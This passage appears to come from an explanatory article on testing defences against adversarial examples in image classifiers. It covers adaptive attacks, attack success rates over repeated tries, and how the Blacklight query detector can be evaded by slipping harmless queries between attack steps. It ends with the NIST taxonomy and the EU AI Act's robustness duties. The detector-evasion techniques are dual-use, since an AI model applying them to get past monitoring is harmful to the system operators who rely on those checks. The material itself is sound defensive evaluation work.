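Eykholt and colleagues argue that reviewers now reject defences on suspicion alone. In 2020 an ICLR reviewer called one defence "merely a clever version of gradient masking" that only made attacks harder to design. But making attacks harder can still be useful to a company. Even *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, acknowledges that some versions of the same techniques may improve robustness.

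How useful such a defence is depends on which attackers have to do the extra work. If an attack is only hard to design, one skilled person can design it and publish code that everyone else can use with little effort. Closing an account after a few suspicious queries, however, makes every attacker do extra work on every attack. Designers can fairly claim credit for either kind of obstacle, provided they don't describe it as robustness within S.

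The same conference rejected *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018). A reviewer had asked for adaptive attacks. The designers replied that they had already run some and asked how to make a stronger one, but got no answer. Their paper does go through the checklist for testing defences published by Carlini and colleagues, who warn that a worthless defence could pass every item. Under "State a precise threat model", however, it mostly describes the defence and omits the attacker's goal. The reviewer had some reason for doubt, but the designers' question deserved an answer.

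Realistic estimates of whether a defence is worth using also depend on sound white-box tests. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a defence called adversarial logit pairing is worth using if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. That comparison used an attack with only ten steps. A stronger attack would fool the defended model more often, so attackers would have to be present more often to justify the defence. Other researchers soon broke this defence with a longer search.

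### Whether a defence may rely on a secret

Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to rely on a secret if the defender can replace it efficiently and an attacker cannot learn it through queries. Suppose a defence adds the same secret numbers to a model's output scores every time. An attacker with a copy of the original model gets scores of 2.0 and 0.5 for a picture, and the defended service returns 2.7 and 0.1. The attacker can subtract to find the secret numbers, +0.7 and −0.4, after one query. Adding new random numbers to each answer would be acceptable, because knowing how the service draws them does not reveal the next ones.

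By this standard, a model's weights are a poor secret, because replacing them means retraining and an attacker can use the model's answers to train a substitute. Gmail's secret key for scrambling files has some of the same weaknesses.

Evtimov and colleagues found that designers of deployed systems still prefer to keep their models secret, because having the weights makes attacks much easier. Gilmer and colleagues quote earlier advice that designers should assume little will stay secret, but that testing against an attacker who knows everything may be too pessimistic.

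Evaluators can address both concerns by testing the defence twice. An attack without the secret estimates the protection the defence normally provides, and an attack with it shows how much would remain after a leak. If almost nothing would remain, the defender needs a quick way to notice a leak and change the secret.

### Repeated attempts

Many attackers can try more than once, so an attack that works 5% of the time can still be a threat. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that all n tries fail is 0.95ⁿ. The attacker then has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 tries and a 99.4% chance in 100.

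Tries are often not independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, sending that input again achieves nothing. The 5% may also be an average over very different targets. Suppose half the targets are immune and each try against the others works 10% of the time. The average is still 5%, but the chance of success against a randomly chosen target is 44% after 20 tries and can never exceed 50%. But an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed sooner than if the tries were independent.

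Limits on the number of tries greatly affect the result. The table shows the attacker's chance of success with one account, assuming independent tries. In the last row, the attacker continues until an attack works or the account is closed.

| Conditions | 5% chance per try | 1% chance per try |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tries | 64% | 18% |
| 100 tries | 99.4% | 63% |
| Account closes after 5 failures | 23% | 4.9% |
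| Each failure has a 20% chance of closing the account | 21% | 4.8% |

An attacker who can open new accounts will still succeed eventually. With either form of closure, this takes four or five accounts on average if each try has a 5% chance of success, and about 20 if the chance is 1%. A more robust model and a limit on tries therefore strengthen each other, as long as opening an account takes the attacker some money or effort.

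Eykholt and colleagues measured a similar effect on two small CIFAR-10 networks. Their detector, Blacklight, compared each query with the last 50 and raised an alarm if two were very similar, as successive steps of an attack usually are. The attacker had to fool the network before the alarm. These are the attacker's wins in 100 trials:

| Network | PGD, no detector | PGD, detector | Square, no detector | Square, detector |
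|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 41 | 100 | 24 |
| Adversarially trained | 100 | 7 | 100 | 13 |

The detector usually caught PGD in its second round, so the attack had to succeed in the first. Adversarial training made this rare. Without the detector, Square needed 72 queries on average against the trained network and 63 against the ordinary one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

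The seven wins for PGD greatly understate what a real white-box attacker could do. Someone with the weights would run PGD on their own computer and send only the finished image, so the detector would have nothing to compare it with. The Square results are more realistic, because that attack needs the target's answers. The trials of both attacks may also have allowed larger changes than the stated budget of 8/255. In an ordinary test at that budget, the trained network kept 51.6% accuracy under PGD, yet without the detector PGD eventually won every trial.

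Attackers can also adapt to the detector by sending harmless pictures between the steps of an attack. With 35 harmless rounds between steps, PGD succeeded in 25 trials instead of seven, and with more rounds it succeeded almost every time. The extra rounds make an attack slower and more expensive, and an attacker who underestimates how many are needed still gets caught.

The detector raised no false alarms on about 132,000 ordinary images and voice recordings. But most of these came from test sets designed to be varied, whereas real users may upload several nearly identical photographs in a row.

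### A procedure for testing

These arguments suggest a sequence of tests, each of which covers something the others miss.

1. Name the attacker and the harm. State what the attacker can submit, whether they choose the starting input, what they know, how often they can try, and what one success would cost. A spam filter that outsiders cannot inspect needs a different test from a self-driving car's vision system.

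2. Attack the model with full access, even if real attackers will have less. Double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, and include an attack that does not use gradients. Then raise the budget until the attack has to succeed. With ε = 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so any accuracy above guessing means that the attack is not working properly. Carlini and colleagues also advise trying any new attack on a model already known to be weak.

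3. Test changes outside S. Gilmer and colleagues suggest keeping some kinds of change out of training, such as lines or altered backgrounds, to imitate an attack that nobody foresaw. Even a random search can reveal serious weaknesses.

4. Attack the whole system, including its account limits, other models and human reviewers. If the input is video, test many frames, because Evtimov and colleagues found that an object which fooled a model in one frame often failed in others. A system could use such inconsistency as a warning sign.

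5. Report the attacker's costs alongside clean accuracy. The costs include flagged queries, accounts, money and working time. For a detector, also report how many harmless inputs it flags at each setting.

6. Test again whenever the model, the system or the known attacks change, preferably with a team that did not design the defence. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-tested earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times longer rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences than testing them, so designers should release code and models where this is safe.

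Retesting helps only if the defender can act on the results. Evtimov and colleagues found that replacing a model was often slow because other software depended on its outputs. They recommend leaving the main model unchanged and surrounding it with separate defences that engineers can update quickly. Adversarial training changes the main model, so each new version may bring the same delay.

### Official guidance and law

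*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's voluntary taxonomy, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This gives testers a common vocabulary for describing a threat model. The taxonomy also describes defences and their limitations, but does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on how the system is used.

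Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as published in 2024, requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples.

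Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not specify a perturbation set, an attack or a minimum robust accuracy. Its references to detection and response suggest that both monitoring and a more robust model can count towards compliance. A high score on CIFAR-10 would be weak evidence of compliance, since the article concerns the particular system's circumstances and risks.

These duties do not apply yet. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that summer postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives two new dates:

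| High-risk systems | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

The listed fields include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Ordinary spam filtering is not among them.

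Technical standards should eventually give providers more detail. If a system meets a standard that the EU has officially adopted for this purpose, the law presumes that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which was one reason for the postponement. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.
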